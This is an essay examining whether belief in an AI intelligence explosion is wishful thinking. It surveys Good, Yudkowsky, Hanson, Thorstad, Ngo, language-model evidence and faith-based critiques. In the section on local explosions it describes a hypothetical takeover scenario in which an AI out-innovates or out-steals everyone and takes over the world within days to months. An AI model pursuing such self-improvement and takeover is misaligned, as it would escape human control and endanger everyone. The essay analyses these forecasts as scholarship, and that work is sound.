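# Wishful Thinking and the Intelligence Explosion: The Critics' Case, the Evidence and the Safeguards

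## What the charge of wishful thinking says

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain speeds the next. Statisticians, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about the idea since the 1960s. Some critics say that people who expect an explosion believe in it partly because they want it, and that this wish leads them to overrate their favoured theory of intelligence or research method. The charge is about how these people reason, so whether it is true does not depend on whether an explosion happens.

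### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the standard statement of the intelligence explosion idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Some later quotations leave out this condition.

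Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television that a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since there are easier ways to make human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be pointless, but he thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost.

The argument does not settle how fast any of this would go. That depends on how much improvement a machine gets from the effort it puts into improving itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, illustrated the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with a nuclear pile, which he meant as a simple starting case, not an argument by analogy. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons that one neutron brings about by splitting atoms. The reaction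 dies away if *k* is below one and grows exponentially if *k* is above one. The first man-made pile to go critical, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late; without that delay, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*.

For AI, *k* is the return a system gets from reinvesting its thinking in its own ability to think. Yudkowsky calls the case where *k* is below one a "fizzle". If work *w* produces an improvement of only log(*w*), then reinvesting the gain yields log(*w* + log(*w*)), and further rounds add almost nothing. If *k* is slightly above one, the result is what he calls "combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. An explosion needs *k* well above one and quick reinvestment.

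People can easily underestimate how much growth that means. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad notes that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even doubling every two years would take twenty years. Most advocates expect faster growth. In a model that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

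### The local explosion

Writers on the subject call the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI the *takeoff*. They call it fast if it takes days to months, though usage varies, and Thorstad reports that Bostrom reserves "fast" for minutes, hours or days. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the extreme case for newcomers in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). In his example, a toy AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has settled a major open problem in mathematics and begun building a ring around the sun.

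Good's argument leaves open who would own the machines. The stronger claim of a *local explosion* is that one small project would outgrow the rest of the world in a short time. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this claim at length in 2008, under the name "foom", and their exchanges later became a book. Hanson described the scenario in *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In his scenario, a small team starts with one AI system and resources that are tiny on a world scale. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture, the overall plan by which its parts work together, which lets team and machine quickly find several related ones. The AI then becomes better than everyone else put together at innovating, or at stealing, and its resources grow until it takes over the world, all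 within days to months.

Not every forecast of an explosion takes this form. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) base their case on quantities of labour. They estimate that total research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once the AI share rivals the human share, total research effort grows much faster, and a century of technological progress could fit into a decade. This argument does not depend on a secret insight, and the advantage would presumably go to whoever had the most computing power.

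### Why a researcher might want one

The local version appeals to people who work on theories of intelligence. This section pieces together the reasons from several writings. Most of them come from Hanson, but he does not present them together as a motive in the works cited here.

A researcher's *favoured theory* is the account of intelligence, or the research method, that the researcher has adopted and hopes will succeed. If intelligence rests on something compact that one good theory could capture, whoever finds that theory first could build a machine that improves itself. If each gain also speeds the next, their lead over everyone else would keep widening. Budgets and headcounts would then matter little, and a dozen people in a rented office could beat the richest company in the world. The holder of the theory would become one of the most important people who ever lived.

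The prize requires both that an intelligence explosion happens and that the favoured theory of intelligence is correct. Without the explosion, a correct theory would bring the usual rewards of a good theory, some fame and many better-funded imitators. If the favoured theory is wrong, the explosion would be someone else's achievement. A wish for the prize would therefore raise confidence in both the explosion and the theory.

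In *Irreducible Detail* (2014), Hanson connects powerful general theories with an "overwhelming advantage" for the first project to discover them, though he doubts that intelligence has such a theory. In the *Age of Em* passage, he writes that advocates often point to myths of geniuses who revolutionise research areas and weapons, and he compares the scenario to the plot of a super-villain comic. He mocks the scenario there but does not say that anyone believes it because they would like to be in it.

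Some advocates did hold the beliefs that the reconstruction depends on. The Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's institute was then called, wrote that it suspected AI was mainly a software problem requiring "new insight", not a hardware problem. The LessWrong post *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* expresses puzzlement at Yudkowsky's apparent view that an organisation as small as his could reach human-level AI before Google or the US Department of Defense. He had said in 2011 that, as far as he could tell, nothing happens when a government tries to develop AI, though he added that this might change.

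Good's paper shows how hard it is to infer a motive from such a pattern. He opens with a reason to want the machine, writing that "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." A few lines later he introduces a theory he favoured, his own "subassembly" theory, which explains memory and meaning by overlapping groups of neurons. He expected it to explain part of the machine's behaviour. In his conclusions he forecasts that such a machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. The paper therefore contains a wish, a favoured theory and a confident date that turned out wrong. Yet Good derived the explosion from what it means to be good at design, and that step would hold even if the subassembly theory failed completely. He was also not sure that he wanted the result. He put the machine's value to the world at perhaps a million times that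 of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but remarked that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

The motive cannot fully explain belief in an intelligence explosion, because many people with no theory to promote also believe in some version of it. Thorstad cites a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, and more than half gave a weakened form of the explosion argument a probability above 40%.

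### Wishful thinking and its rivals

*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning in which a wish to reach a certain conclusion affects how a person seeks or weighs evidence. It need not feel like wishing, since the person may only be checking unwelcome arguments three times and welcome ones once. *Wishful thinking* is the kind of motivated reasoning in which wanting something to be true makes it seem more likely. This term doesn't cover everything critics have in mind, because a person can want a conclusion to be right without wanting the event it predicts. A researcher who has warned of an intelligence explosion for twenty years may dread it and still have a strong interest in being right.

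Several other processes could leave the same people with the same beliefs.

A forecast of an intelligence explosion can be wrong without being wishful. Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, and that even a small effect of this kind, compounded over many rounds of self-improvement, would greatly slow the growth of machine intelligence. He cites a study according to which research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the industry kept up its pace by using vastly more labour and money. He grants that many arguments for an explosion already include this effect in their models. But an advocate who underestimates it has made a modelling error that someone with no hopes either way could also make.

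Financial interest can influence what people believe, which is a form of motivated reasoning. It can also influence only what they say. For example, a founder might tell investors that an intelligence explosion is close while privately thinking this unlikely, which involves no error in reasoning.

A *selection effect* is a pattern that comes from who enters a group or gets published, without anyone changing their mind. People who already think an intelligence explosion is likely are more inclined to join an institute that studies it. Its staff will then be more confident than outsiders that one will happen, and more excited or frightened about it, even if wishful thinking has not influenced their estimates.

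Causation may also run from belief to hope. Someone persuaded by the arguments that an explosion is coming has reason to start hoping for a good one and to arrange a career around it. A favoured theory can also raise confidence by ordinary inference. If a researcher has sound reasons to think that intelligence has a simple core, those are also reasons to think an explosion more likely.

### Three claims that can fail separately

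The charge contains three claims, and critics seldom argue for them one at a time.

| Claim | What would support it | What else predicts the same thing |
|---|---|---|
| **Desire:** advocates want an explosion | They express hope for one in private as well as in public, and rate it as good when a survey asks | The belief came first and the hope followed; hopeful talk pays |
| **Influence:** the wish raises their confidence in an explosion or in a favoured theory | Among people with the same evidence, those who want it more are more confident; confidence rises when someone gains a stake and learns nothing new | Selection into the field; for the person with a new stake, a reason to sound confident |
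| **Excess:** the raised confidence exceeds what the evidence supports | Forecasts miss in the same direction again and again; estimates come out above measurements | A bad model that many people share; publishers and audiences who prefer bold forecasts |

Advocates express mixed feelings about an intelligence explosion, and many say they fear one. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, wrote that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value and that a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. Yudkowsky called a very fast takeoff neither necessarily bad nor inevitably good. To be useful, a survey of whether advocates "want" an explosion would have to ask about the controlled and uncontrolled kinds separately, and about what each respondent stands to gain from being right.

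Influence is the hardest claim to establish, because desire and confidence go together under nearly every rival account too. One test, close to the reconstruction above, would be to ask researchers how likely an explosion is if their own method is the one that works, and how likely if a competitor's is. A large gap between the two answers, with no technical reason for it, would be hard to explain by inference or by selection into the field.

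To show that a belief is stronger than the evidence supports, critics need to assess the evidence independently of the believer's motives. Otherwise they can easily argue in a circle, calling the belief overconfident because it is wishful and wishful because it is overconfident. Thorstad avoids this by arguing that the growth claims are extraordinary and the support for them thin, a case that doesn't depend on the advocates' motives. A wishful estimate may also be about right, if a researcher's desire for an explosion raises an estimate that was previously too low. Philosophers use the term *debunking argument* for the claim that a belief is unjustified because what caused it has no connection with its truth. Such an argument removes a reason to trust the believer but gives no reason to think the belief false, and it has little force where good evidence would have led to the same belief anyway.

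Each kind of available evidence tests some of these claims better than others. Arguments about growth and returns can show whether confidence is excessive, but not why people have it. Psychology experiments are the best test of whether desire influences belief, because they can assign a desire at random and measure the effect, but a small bet in a laboratory is very different from a career in AI. Records of past forecasts show the size and direction of errors, but not their cause. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research can be compared directly with what developers believe, and the explosion argument depends on this speedup. But developers who overestimate it may have been hoping only for a useful tool. Case histories can draw on letters, finances and conduct under criticism, so they provide the most direct evidence of motive in real researchers. But historians tend to pick cases that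 ended badly, which leaves out researchers who were just as attached to a theory and turned out to be right.

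## Is there a powerful theory of intelligence to find?

Critics who say that researchers overrate their favoured theory need some estimate of how much a theory of intelligence could achieve. Hanson's estimate is low because he thinks a mind works well by having a great many useful parts. Each part is good for some tasks and little use for others, so no single insight could improve them all. Yudkowsky's estimate is far higher, based mainly on how human intelligence evolved. When they debated the question in 2008, no machine had broad enough abilities to test either view. Language models have since provided a partial test, and both men seem to have got something wrong.

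### Hanson's case for many small parts

*Our Future*, an online collection of Hanson's blog posts, includes three of the four essays in which he made his case. The earliest, *Is The City-ularity Near?* (2010), is about New York. The land in and around the city was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, by one analysis. It is valuable mainly because people expect to find other people there, and nobody deeply understands how the city's organisation produces that value. Hanson asks readers to imagine that some very clever people discover a mathematical theory of this, which lets them build a better city on any empty site of the same size. Each improvement would make the city more attractive and so raise the gain from the next one, and the profits would pay for better theories, better cities and eventually a war machine.

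Nobody worries about this, because nobody believes such a theory of cities exists. Cities work well when people get a lot of details right. An empty site makes change cheaper, but that only helps planners who already know which changes are good. Hanson thinks the same is true of minds, whose parts depend on each other so intricately that nobody knows enough to redesign the whole.

*The Betterness Explosion* (2011) makes a similar joke about a "grand unified theory of betterness". Someone who found the theory could use it to become healthier, richer, more persuasive and better at improving the theory itself, until they owned or ruled the world. Hanson objects that people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" in almost this sense. Calling a person, firm or machine intelligent means that it has many useful mental abilities, and making it smarter in general means improving many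 of them.

He allows an exception when one thing is holding many abilities down. A heavily drugged person can hardly think, and many abilities return together when the drug wears off. He thinks it is very hard to improve many different abilities at once unless there is an artificial limit of that kind to remove. He does not call a unified theory of intelligence impossible, but he wants clearer signs that there is one before he takes the fear seriously.

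In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a response to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Hanson argues that a project hoping to take over the world has to improve its software faster than everyone else combined, while they are all trying to improve theirs. If better software makes it easier to write more software, competitors benefit too. The project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it would lose the income from selling them. Hanson guesses that a system able to innovate across many fields needs thousands of good modules, each doing a particular kind of job. To pull far ahead, a project would need much better versions of that many modules, which he considers far too much work for a project the size of the one that built the first nuclear weapons. He adds that in his nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another.

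People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. In the same essay, Hanson argues that this doesn't show that intelligence is one thing. If most tasks use many modules, two tasks will often share some of them, and people will tend to do well or badly at both. A common factor would therefore appear even if the quality of each module varied independently.

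In *Irreducible Detail*, Hanson generalizes the argument by listing five fields in which the best theories imply that no simple theory will ever predict the details with little effort. In thermodynamics, precise knowledge of a system's state always takes substantial resources to obtain. In finance, a way to predict the returns of particular assets would be so valuable that few people can have one. Code-breakers need detailed knowledge of particular codes. Economists cannot easily foresee particular innovations, since anyone who could would profit from them and bring them forward. Ecologists can explain why species suit their surroundings but cannot derive the species from general principles. Hanson adds intelligence as a sixth case, because human brains and ordinary software both seem to get their power from many tools that are only partly general.

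The list mixes two kinds of obstacle. A reader's comment below the essay distinguishes fixed limits on prediction from systems that adapt to each new theory and become as unpredictable as before. Thermodynamics sets a fixed limit. In finance, traders who learn of a pattern trade on it until it disappears, and in cryptography people abandon a code once someone breaks it. Nobody is working to keep the principles of learning hidden, so finance and cryptography are weak evidence about whether there is a powerful theory of intelligence to find.

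Hanson also infers from the difficulty of predicting details that producing them is difficult, but producing them may be easier. Natural selection is a fairly simple process, and it produced all the species that ecologists cannot predict. Similarly, a learning method could be simple even if everything it learns is complicated, and its inventor would not need to know the details in advance.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson also says that academic progress, measured by citations per paper, does not come in large lumps in any field, and that most innovation consists of many small advances and a few bigger ones. This is a good reason to start out doubtful about any particular "big insight", but it cannot rule one out, since he grants that bigger advances happen.

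Hanson does not accuse anyone of wishful thinking in these four essays. He calls the people he disagrees with smart and well-meaning, and argues that they have given too little reason to believe their claim. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he suggested causes for a related mistake, comparing it to the beginner's error of thinking that large software systems need little structure and briefly mentioning his theory of how people think about the distant future. A critic who uses these essays to support the charge needs separate evidence that a wish made the advocates confident.

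### Evolution and feedback

The 2008 debate was partly about what kind of reasoning to trust. Hanson wrote that it is "way too easy" to invent theories and abstractions, and that people should test them on familiar problems before applying them to remote ones. Looking back in 2013, Yudkowsky answered with the economist Robert Lucas's point that a statistical pattern can break down when policy changes, because people change the behaviour that produced it. Yudkowsky thought that trends in technology should likewise change once faster or smarter minds do the engineering, because human engineers produced those trends.

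He illustrated this with Moore's law, here the tendency of computing speed to double every eighteen months. Let *x* be the time that the researchers have experienced, and suppose that computing speed grows as e^*x*. For human researchers, *x* is just calendar time *t*, so speed grows exponentially. Now suppose that the researchers run on the computers they are improving. They experience time at the current computing speed, which gives

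d*x*/d*t* = e^*x*, and therefore *x* = −log(*c* − *t*).

Computing speed is then 1/(*c* − *t*), which goes to infinity when *t* reaches the constant *c*. The first doubling takes about 18 months, the next 9 and the one after that 4.5, so the whole infinite series takes about 36 months. Yudkowsky used the example to argue that growth can accelerate sharply when gains feed back into the process that makes them. He did not believe these figures, and he expected better algorithms to matter more than speed.

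How much self-improvement accelerates depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, the later steps should have taken far longer. But evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had to get from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. Because evolution worked by random mutation and recombination, without foresight, he concluded that researchers who could make themselves smarter ought to do much better.

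Yudkowsky's second argument was about brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. A mutation might let it do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were worth very little, natural selection would keep the saving and brains would shrink. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better algorithms must therefore have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky admitted that this reveals very little about how large the returns were.

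Hanson reads the same history differently in *A History Of Foom* (2013). He attributes humans' success mainly to culture, the ability to copy other people's behaviour reliably, so that useful habits accumulate over generations. On this account, one change made an enormous difference by letting people collect many small innovations, and such a change may be possible only once. Yudkowsky took this possibility seriously, but he doubted that chimpanzees would ever understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly between brains. He also suggested that humans may have gained only a small part of what communication can offer, since AI systems could copy whole skills exactly. He worked through several rounds of objection and reply without claiming to settle the question.

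The evolutionary argument exposes a weakness in the city analogy. Hanson's story includes feedback, because profits from the first city pay for work on the next, but money buys more planners and does little to make each one cleverer. Yudkowsky thought that more minds generally help less than larger or faster ones, and that better-designed minds help most. No number of chimpanzees can do the work of a human scientist. Experiments are also slower in a city. Planners may wait decades to find out whether a layout works, whereas a programmer can copy a program, change one part and compare the two versions.

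Feedback alone does not refute Hanson, though. If most changes to a mind bring small gains in one narrow area, using those gains to make further changes brings more small gains. The analogy still raises the right question of whether any changes improve nearly everything at once.

The "betterness" analogy works less well for that question. A theory of both better hair and a better army would be absurd because they have no common cause, but human abilities are more closely related. People play chess, write software and do algebra with brains that evolved to make tools and to understand and outwit one another, so whatever changed in the human brain evidently helped with tasks that had no part in its evolution. Hanson's own example of the drugged person also shows that many abilities can rise together when they share a limit. He would say that such limits are artificial and rare, but neither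 he nor Yudkowsky could establish by analogy how many there are.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about evolution, this gives little support to a researcher's favoured theory, because evolution produced human intelligence without a theory. Yudkowsky himself described three ways an explosion might begin. The person with the best theory would have an advantage only in the first, in which researchers make a basic breakthrough that lets an AI redesign its own algorithms. In the second, a population of self-modifying programs improves through something like natural selection. In the third, somebody with money runs existing algorithms on an unprecedented amount of computing power.

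Human evolution also shows what a local explosion would require. Human ancestors pulled far ahead of chimpanzees partly because the two groups did not exchange genes. China, by contrast, could grow faster than richer Australia by importing knowledge from other countries. Yudkowsky listed conditions under which AI projects would resemble separate species: few leading projects, secret research, and designs so different that one project could not use another's improvements. He leaned towards expecting a local explosion mainly because he thought returns would be so large that a lead of a few days would be enough.

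### Momentum or fitness

In his 2018 essay "Realism about rationality", ten years after the debate, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo described a mindset that makes simple theories of intelligence seem natural. He compared intelligence with two scientific concepts, momentum and evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with an exact equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they can't write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness, which depends on all its traits, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo thought that intelligence is more like fitness and that many people concerned with AI treat it like momentum. He said the signs of this mindset include believing that a simple and powerful framework describes intelligence in general, that there is an ideal theory of decision-making, and that morality is rather like mathematics.

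Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, replied that the mindset is mostly correct. She pointed out that biologists do study fitness with mathematics, by treating it as the expected number of descendants. She agreed that brains are messy but thought we can infer little from this about intelligence in general, since a theory of planets can be much simpler than a full description of the Earth. Computer scientists can already prove results about how well some learning algorithms will perform on new examples. Deep learning has advanced faster than this theory, but people also built steam engines before they had thermodynamics.

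In the discussion, another commenter brought up matrix multiplication. The standard method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps. Methods that take about *n*^2.8 steps are more complicated, and those that take about *n*^2.4 are far more complicated. Good algorithms for intelligence might follow the same pattern, with a simple version that works and a long list of refinements that make it work well. Kosoy answered that the solution stays simple if one asks for a reasonably efficient method rather than the fastest. This exchange bears on the main disagreement because a simple theory might explain how intelligence is possible and still give its discoverer no practical lead, if most of the performance comes from the refinements.

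Other commenters questioned whether the mindset matters as much as Ngo supposed. Abram Demski, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, said that giving up realism about rationality would hardly change his view of the institute's research. He studied the foundations of rational agency because he found them confusing, and did not need to assume that a neat answer existed. One critic of the institute, however, said that if a true understanding of rationality could lead directly to a design for human-level AI, that would explain why the institute kept some of its research secret.

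Ngo's essay gives the critics an explanation of overconfidence that doesn't depend on wishful thinking. Someone who learned from physics that deep subjects have short equations may expect the same of intelligence, even with nothing to gain from it. This habit can lead to the truth. One commenter imagined two groups of early astronomers, one insisting that planets move in perfect circles and the other that nature is too complicated for any rule. The first group is wrong, but its successors discover the real orbits. Ngo answered that the story would go differently for people studying happiness or the success of start-up companies, where an elegant equation may only distract from the evidence. Neither comparison shows whether intelligence is more like planetary motion or more like the subjects Ngo named.

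### What language models show

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an enormous collection of writing. It had no separate modules for translation, arithmetic or programming, yet it could do some of each. Larger models trained in much the same way did better at all three, and companies later added further stages of training.

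This counts against Hanson's estimate. In 2014 he wrote that a project could become much better at learning only by becoming better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he predicted that systems with a far broader scope would need much more internal structure. He quoted the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who expected the opposite. Shah thought the lesson of deep learning was to let one system learn a whole task from data whenever possible, because this works better than dividing the task into designed parts. Shah's view fits the following years better than Hanson's, although companies now combine their models with search engines, programming tools and other components.

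Hanson was right that competence requires a great deal of detail. A language model stores its detail in billions of numerical settings that no simple theory could have predicted. But he was wrong to suppose that people would have to add the detail piece by piece. One method extracted it from data, and more data and computing power improved many abilities together, much as many abilities improve together in his example when the drug's effect ends.

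In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson argued that a local explosion was no more likely than before. He acknowledged that fairly simple architectures and basic algorithms had produced impressive results on a wide range of tasks, and that architecture seemed to influence performance substantially, though not obviously more than in earlier AI systems. But he said the new systems did almost nothing to improve themselves, and the best of them was not much better than the second or third best. AI companies have since used language models to help develop the next ones, so his point about self-improvement no longer holds as he stated it. The narrow gap between competitors is better evidence against a local explosion.

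A year later, in *AI Risk, Again* (2023), he conceded more about single insights. He wrote that the rise of humans, of farming and of industry probably each came from one underlying innovation, but that these were the three largest innovations in history, and each time a large part of the existing world grew together. He added that even a text-predicting model with human-level performance would need great skill at designing and testing new architectures before it could begin to take off. He made a similar argument in *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), a podcast with the writer Richard Hanania. According to its description, he regards firms as superintelligences that already exist and improve only slowly. Firms are a weak comparison for the feedback argument, however, because a firm cannot redesign its employees' brains.

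Language models also fit poorly with some of Yudkowsky's views. In his 2013 paper he wrote that most of the story in AI had always been about software, not hardware, and that it was pointless to predict AI from growth in computing power alone. He expected an AI to make its large gains by writing better algorithms, or by renting or otherwise quickly obtaining computers, without waiting for new chip factories. Better algorithms have mattered since then, but computing power has played a much larger part than these remarks suggest. He did say that he knew relatively little about the returns to size, and his list of ways an explosion might begin included a rich group with an unprecedented amount of hardware.

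He also expected a self-improving system either to stall without outside help or to improve explosively, with only a narrow range of cases in between. Language models have improved steadily for years with constant help from thousands of researchers. This is compatible with his prediction, because the models have not yet had to improve without that help. The evidence on his conditions for a local explosion is mixed. Leading companies no longer publish everything they learn, which fits his local scenario. But they have largely settled on similar designs, whereas he had taken the variety of AI methods in 2013 as some support for a local outcome.

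The main difficulty for a small team that hopes to win by insight is getting enough computing power, and it may now face that difficulty every time it uses its system. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) discusses an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who attributes recent AI gains mostly to inference scaling. This means using more computing power each time a model works on a problem, in addition to what its developer used for training. If Ord is right, a team with a clever method but few computers could not get the full benefit of its own model. Progress can still be fast when it takes a lot of computing power. Wiblin also cites data from the research group Epoch AI, which finds that AI capabilities have been improving faster than before.

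A defender of the small team can reply that language models are the wrong kind of AI. The LessWrong essay *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement", takes this position and doubts that language models will develop into superintelligence. It argues that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, and that this algorithm is the "secret sauce" of human intelligence. If so, a compact method is still to be found, and it might need far less data and computing power than present systems.

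A commenter on the essay thought that the cortex builds a large predictive model of the world, roughly as a transformer does, the type of network behind today's language models. They expected the important differences to come from older brain regions beneath the cortex, for which language models have no equivalent. Some researchers who expect a slower takeoff also object. They think that computing power is likely to drive progress under whatever method comes next, though they do not assume that language models will be enough either.

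The transformer shows that a small team with an important insight can fail to keep the advantage it brings. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the design in 2017. It was about as general a discovery as Hanson's opponents could have hoped for. Rivals adopted it within a few years, and OpenAI used it to build GPT-3. A future team might benefit more if it kept its discovery secret or found one that needed much less hardware. But someone who expects that outcome needs a reason to believe in the secrecy or the lower hardware needs, as well as in the theory.

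## Critics who explain the belief by hope, faith or interest

Thorstad's paper on growth and Hanson's essays on cities and "betterness" are about the evidence for an intelligence explosion. Other critics, and Hanson in another essay, have tried to explain why people find the idea convincing. Some blame a habit of thinking too abstractly about distant events. Others blame religious hope, fear of death, or the money and status that bold forecasts bring. Few of them mention favoured theories of intelligence, so their explanations support only parts of the charge of wishful thinking.

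### Hanson on distant events

Hanson posted *Abstract/Distant Future Bias* in November 2008, during his debate with Yudkowsky. He drew on a review in *Science* about how people think beyond the here and now. In it, psychologists argued that people picture situations in similar, abstract terms whether they are remote in time, remote in space, about somebody else, or hypothetical. The Long Now Foundation's *psychology of long term thinking* reprints the review's abstract.

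Hanson condensed the findings into two lists, which *Abstract/Distant Future Bias* (Miessler, 2010) reproduces. Thinking of anything on one list tends to bring the rest of that list to mind. The near list includes the present moment, ourselves, concrete details, likely events and safe, feasible acts. The far list includes other people, unlikely global events, abstract features, risky acts, "confident predictions" and "polarized evaluations".

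Hanson argued that the items on each list mostly do not go together in reality. The year 2100 will be as full of detail as today, and we know much less about it, so we should be less confident in predicting it. If thinking about remote events instead makes people more confident and more reliant on trends and theories, they will tend to overrate those trends and theories. Hanson thought this primed people to see history as heading for a great conflict that some theory predicts.

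This account attributes the error to a habit of mind, so it does not require anyone to want an explosion. The account predicts that people will overrate theories, but gives no reason to expect researchers to overrate their own more than a competitor's. It also applies to Hanson, who derived a detailed future society from economic theory in *The Age of Em*, and to any sceptic who feels sure that machines will not match people for three hundred years.

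Yudkowsky answered that a bias towards a conclusion does not make its opposite true. He had made the general point in a 2007 essay, *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, where he wrote that even the strongest ideas attract weak advocates, so an honest critic has to answer the best arguments. Hanson had already acknowledged in his post that things may really be the way we are biased to see them, and said only that the bias should give us pause. But we can't correct for a bias without knowing its size, which Hanson did not estimate.

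Distance also varies between believers. Some of today's advocates expect an explosion within a few years and work every day on the systems they think will cause it, so the habit should affect them less than it affected someone speculating in 2008. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (lukeprog, 2011), a post Muehlhauser wrote under the name lukeprog, lists objections with a response to each. In the discussion below it, one commenter used Hanson's idea in a more limited way. The commenter accepted that an explosion was plausible and would transform civilisation, but thought "far mode bias" made people too trusting of a plan to build humanity's combined values into the first superintelligent machine, and asked readers to imagine that somebody was going to carry out the plan next year. Anyone can try this with their own forecasts, and if their confidence changes a lot when only the date moves,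 that would be a sign of the bias.

### Belief as a kind of faith

*Fideism* is the view that people ought to believe certain things even with little or no evidence. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) applied the term to people who expect "the singularity", by which they meant the arrival of machines vastly more intelligent than humans. They concluded that the belief was at best "a religious view of the lowest order". The next year, they and Paul Bello published a fuller and milder version in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues.

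The 2012 chapter is about beliefs in momentous, unseen events far off in time, such as the Resurrection. The three authors recognise two respectable grounds for such a belief. A rationalist has a logically valid argument whose premises are at least probable, and an empiricist has perceived the thing in question. Anyone who believes with neither is a fideist.

They then examine the explosion argument in a form that the philosopher David Chalmers gave it in 2010:

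1. People will create AI at the human level.
2. If there is AI at the human level, it will create AI above the human level.
3. If there is AI above the human level, it will create superintelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument's success depends on whether the premises are probable. The authors say the first is not certain, since it is consistent to suppose that human minds do things no ordinary computer could compute. They also say nobody sees any sign that it is true, because in 2012 a sharp toddler could converse better than any machine, and no program could take the mathematical definition of an arbitrary function and write a program to calculate it. They argue that the premise is not even probable because people have been formalising reasoning since Aristotle without producing such a machine, though they concede that "this isn't much of an argument". Finally,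 they object that believers cannot explain what superhuman intelligence would consist of, apart from speed.

Two of these objections have weakened with time. Language models now hold conversations that no toddler could follow, and they write working programs from descriptions. In a reply printed in the same collection, Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a singularity, thought the programming task was already feasible with the computers of 2012. As an example of superhuman intelligence, he gave a machine that can pass for human in conversation, as Alan Turing's test requires, but runs much faster. Speed alone would matter a great deal in a local explosion, though the three authors dismiss it as unimpressive. A research team that did a year's work every week would soon leave its competitors behind, even if its members were no cleverer than theirs.

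The standard suits forecasts poorly. Suppose an argument has three premises, the first 60% likely and each later one 60% likely if the one before it holds. Every premise is then probable, so a believer would count as a weak kind of rationalist. Yet the chance that all three hold is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Someone who firmly expected superintelligence on these grounds would be overconfident without being a fideist. Someone who gave it a 10% chance and prepared for it would not be a believer in the authors' sense.

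They invoke hope mainly by quoting the New Testament's definition of faith as "being sure of what we hope for", but they present no evidence about what advocates of the singularity hope for. They therefore argue that the belief exceeds the evidence, but do not show that a wish caused the excess. They criticize believers for having no theory of what superhuman intelligence would be, rather than for overrating a theory of intelligence. They also state that their conclusion does not imply that the singularity will not happen.

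### Religious hope and fear of death

In another chapter of Eden and colleagues' collection, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes in much more detail what some advocates hope for. She writes about Bostrom and the futurists Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Frank Tipler, who all discuss a future in which people live as software. She calls their outlook "techno-supernaturalism". Bostrom imagines a letter from such a future that describes a joy its human readers "cannot fathom". Proudfoot compares this with the twelfth-century rabbi Maimonides's teaching that no living person can comprehend the bliss of the world to come.

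Proudfoot's best evidence of faith concerns Kurzweil's theory of what a person is. He thinks a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever the pattern survives. He also admits that a copy of his mind, made while he was alive, would not be him. Proudfoot thinks this admission refutes the theory, yet Kurzweil keeps the theory as his "personal philosophy". She compares this with Voltaire's definition of faith as believing what seems false to our understanding.

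He therefore holds on to a favoured theory despite an objection that he accepts. But the theory is about personal identity, and someone could reject it completely and still expect an intelligence explosion, because the machines in Good's argument design better machines and need not be copies of any person.

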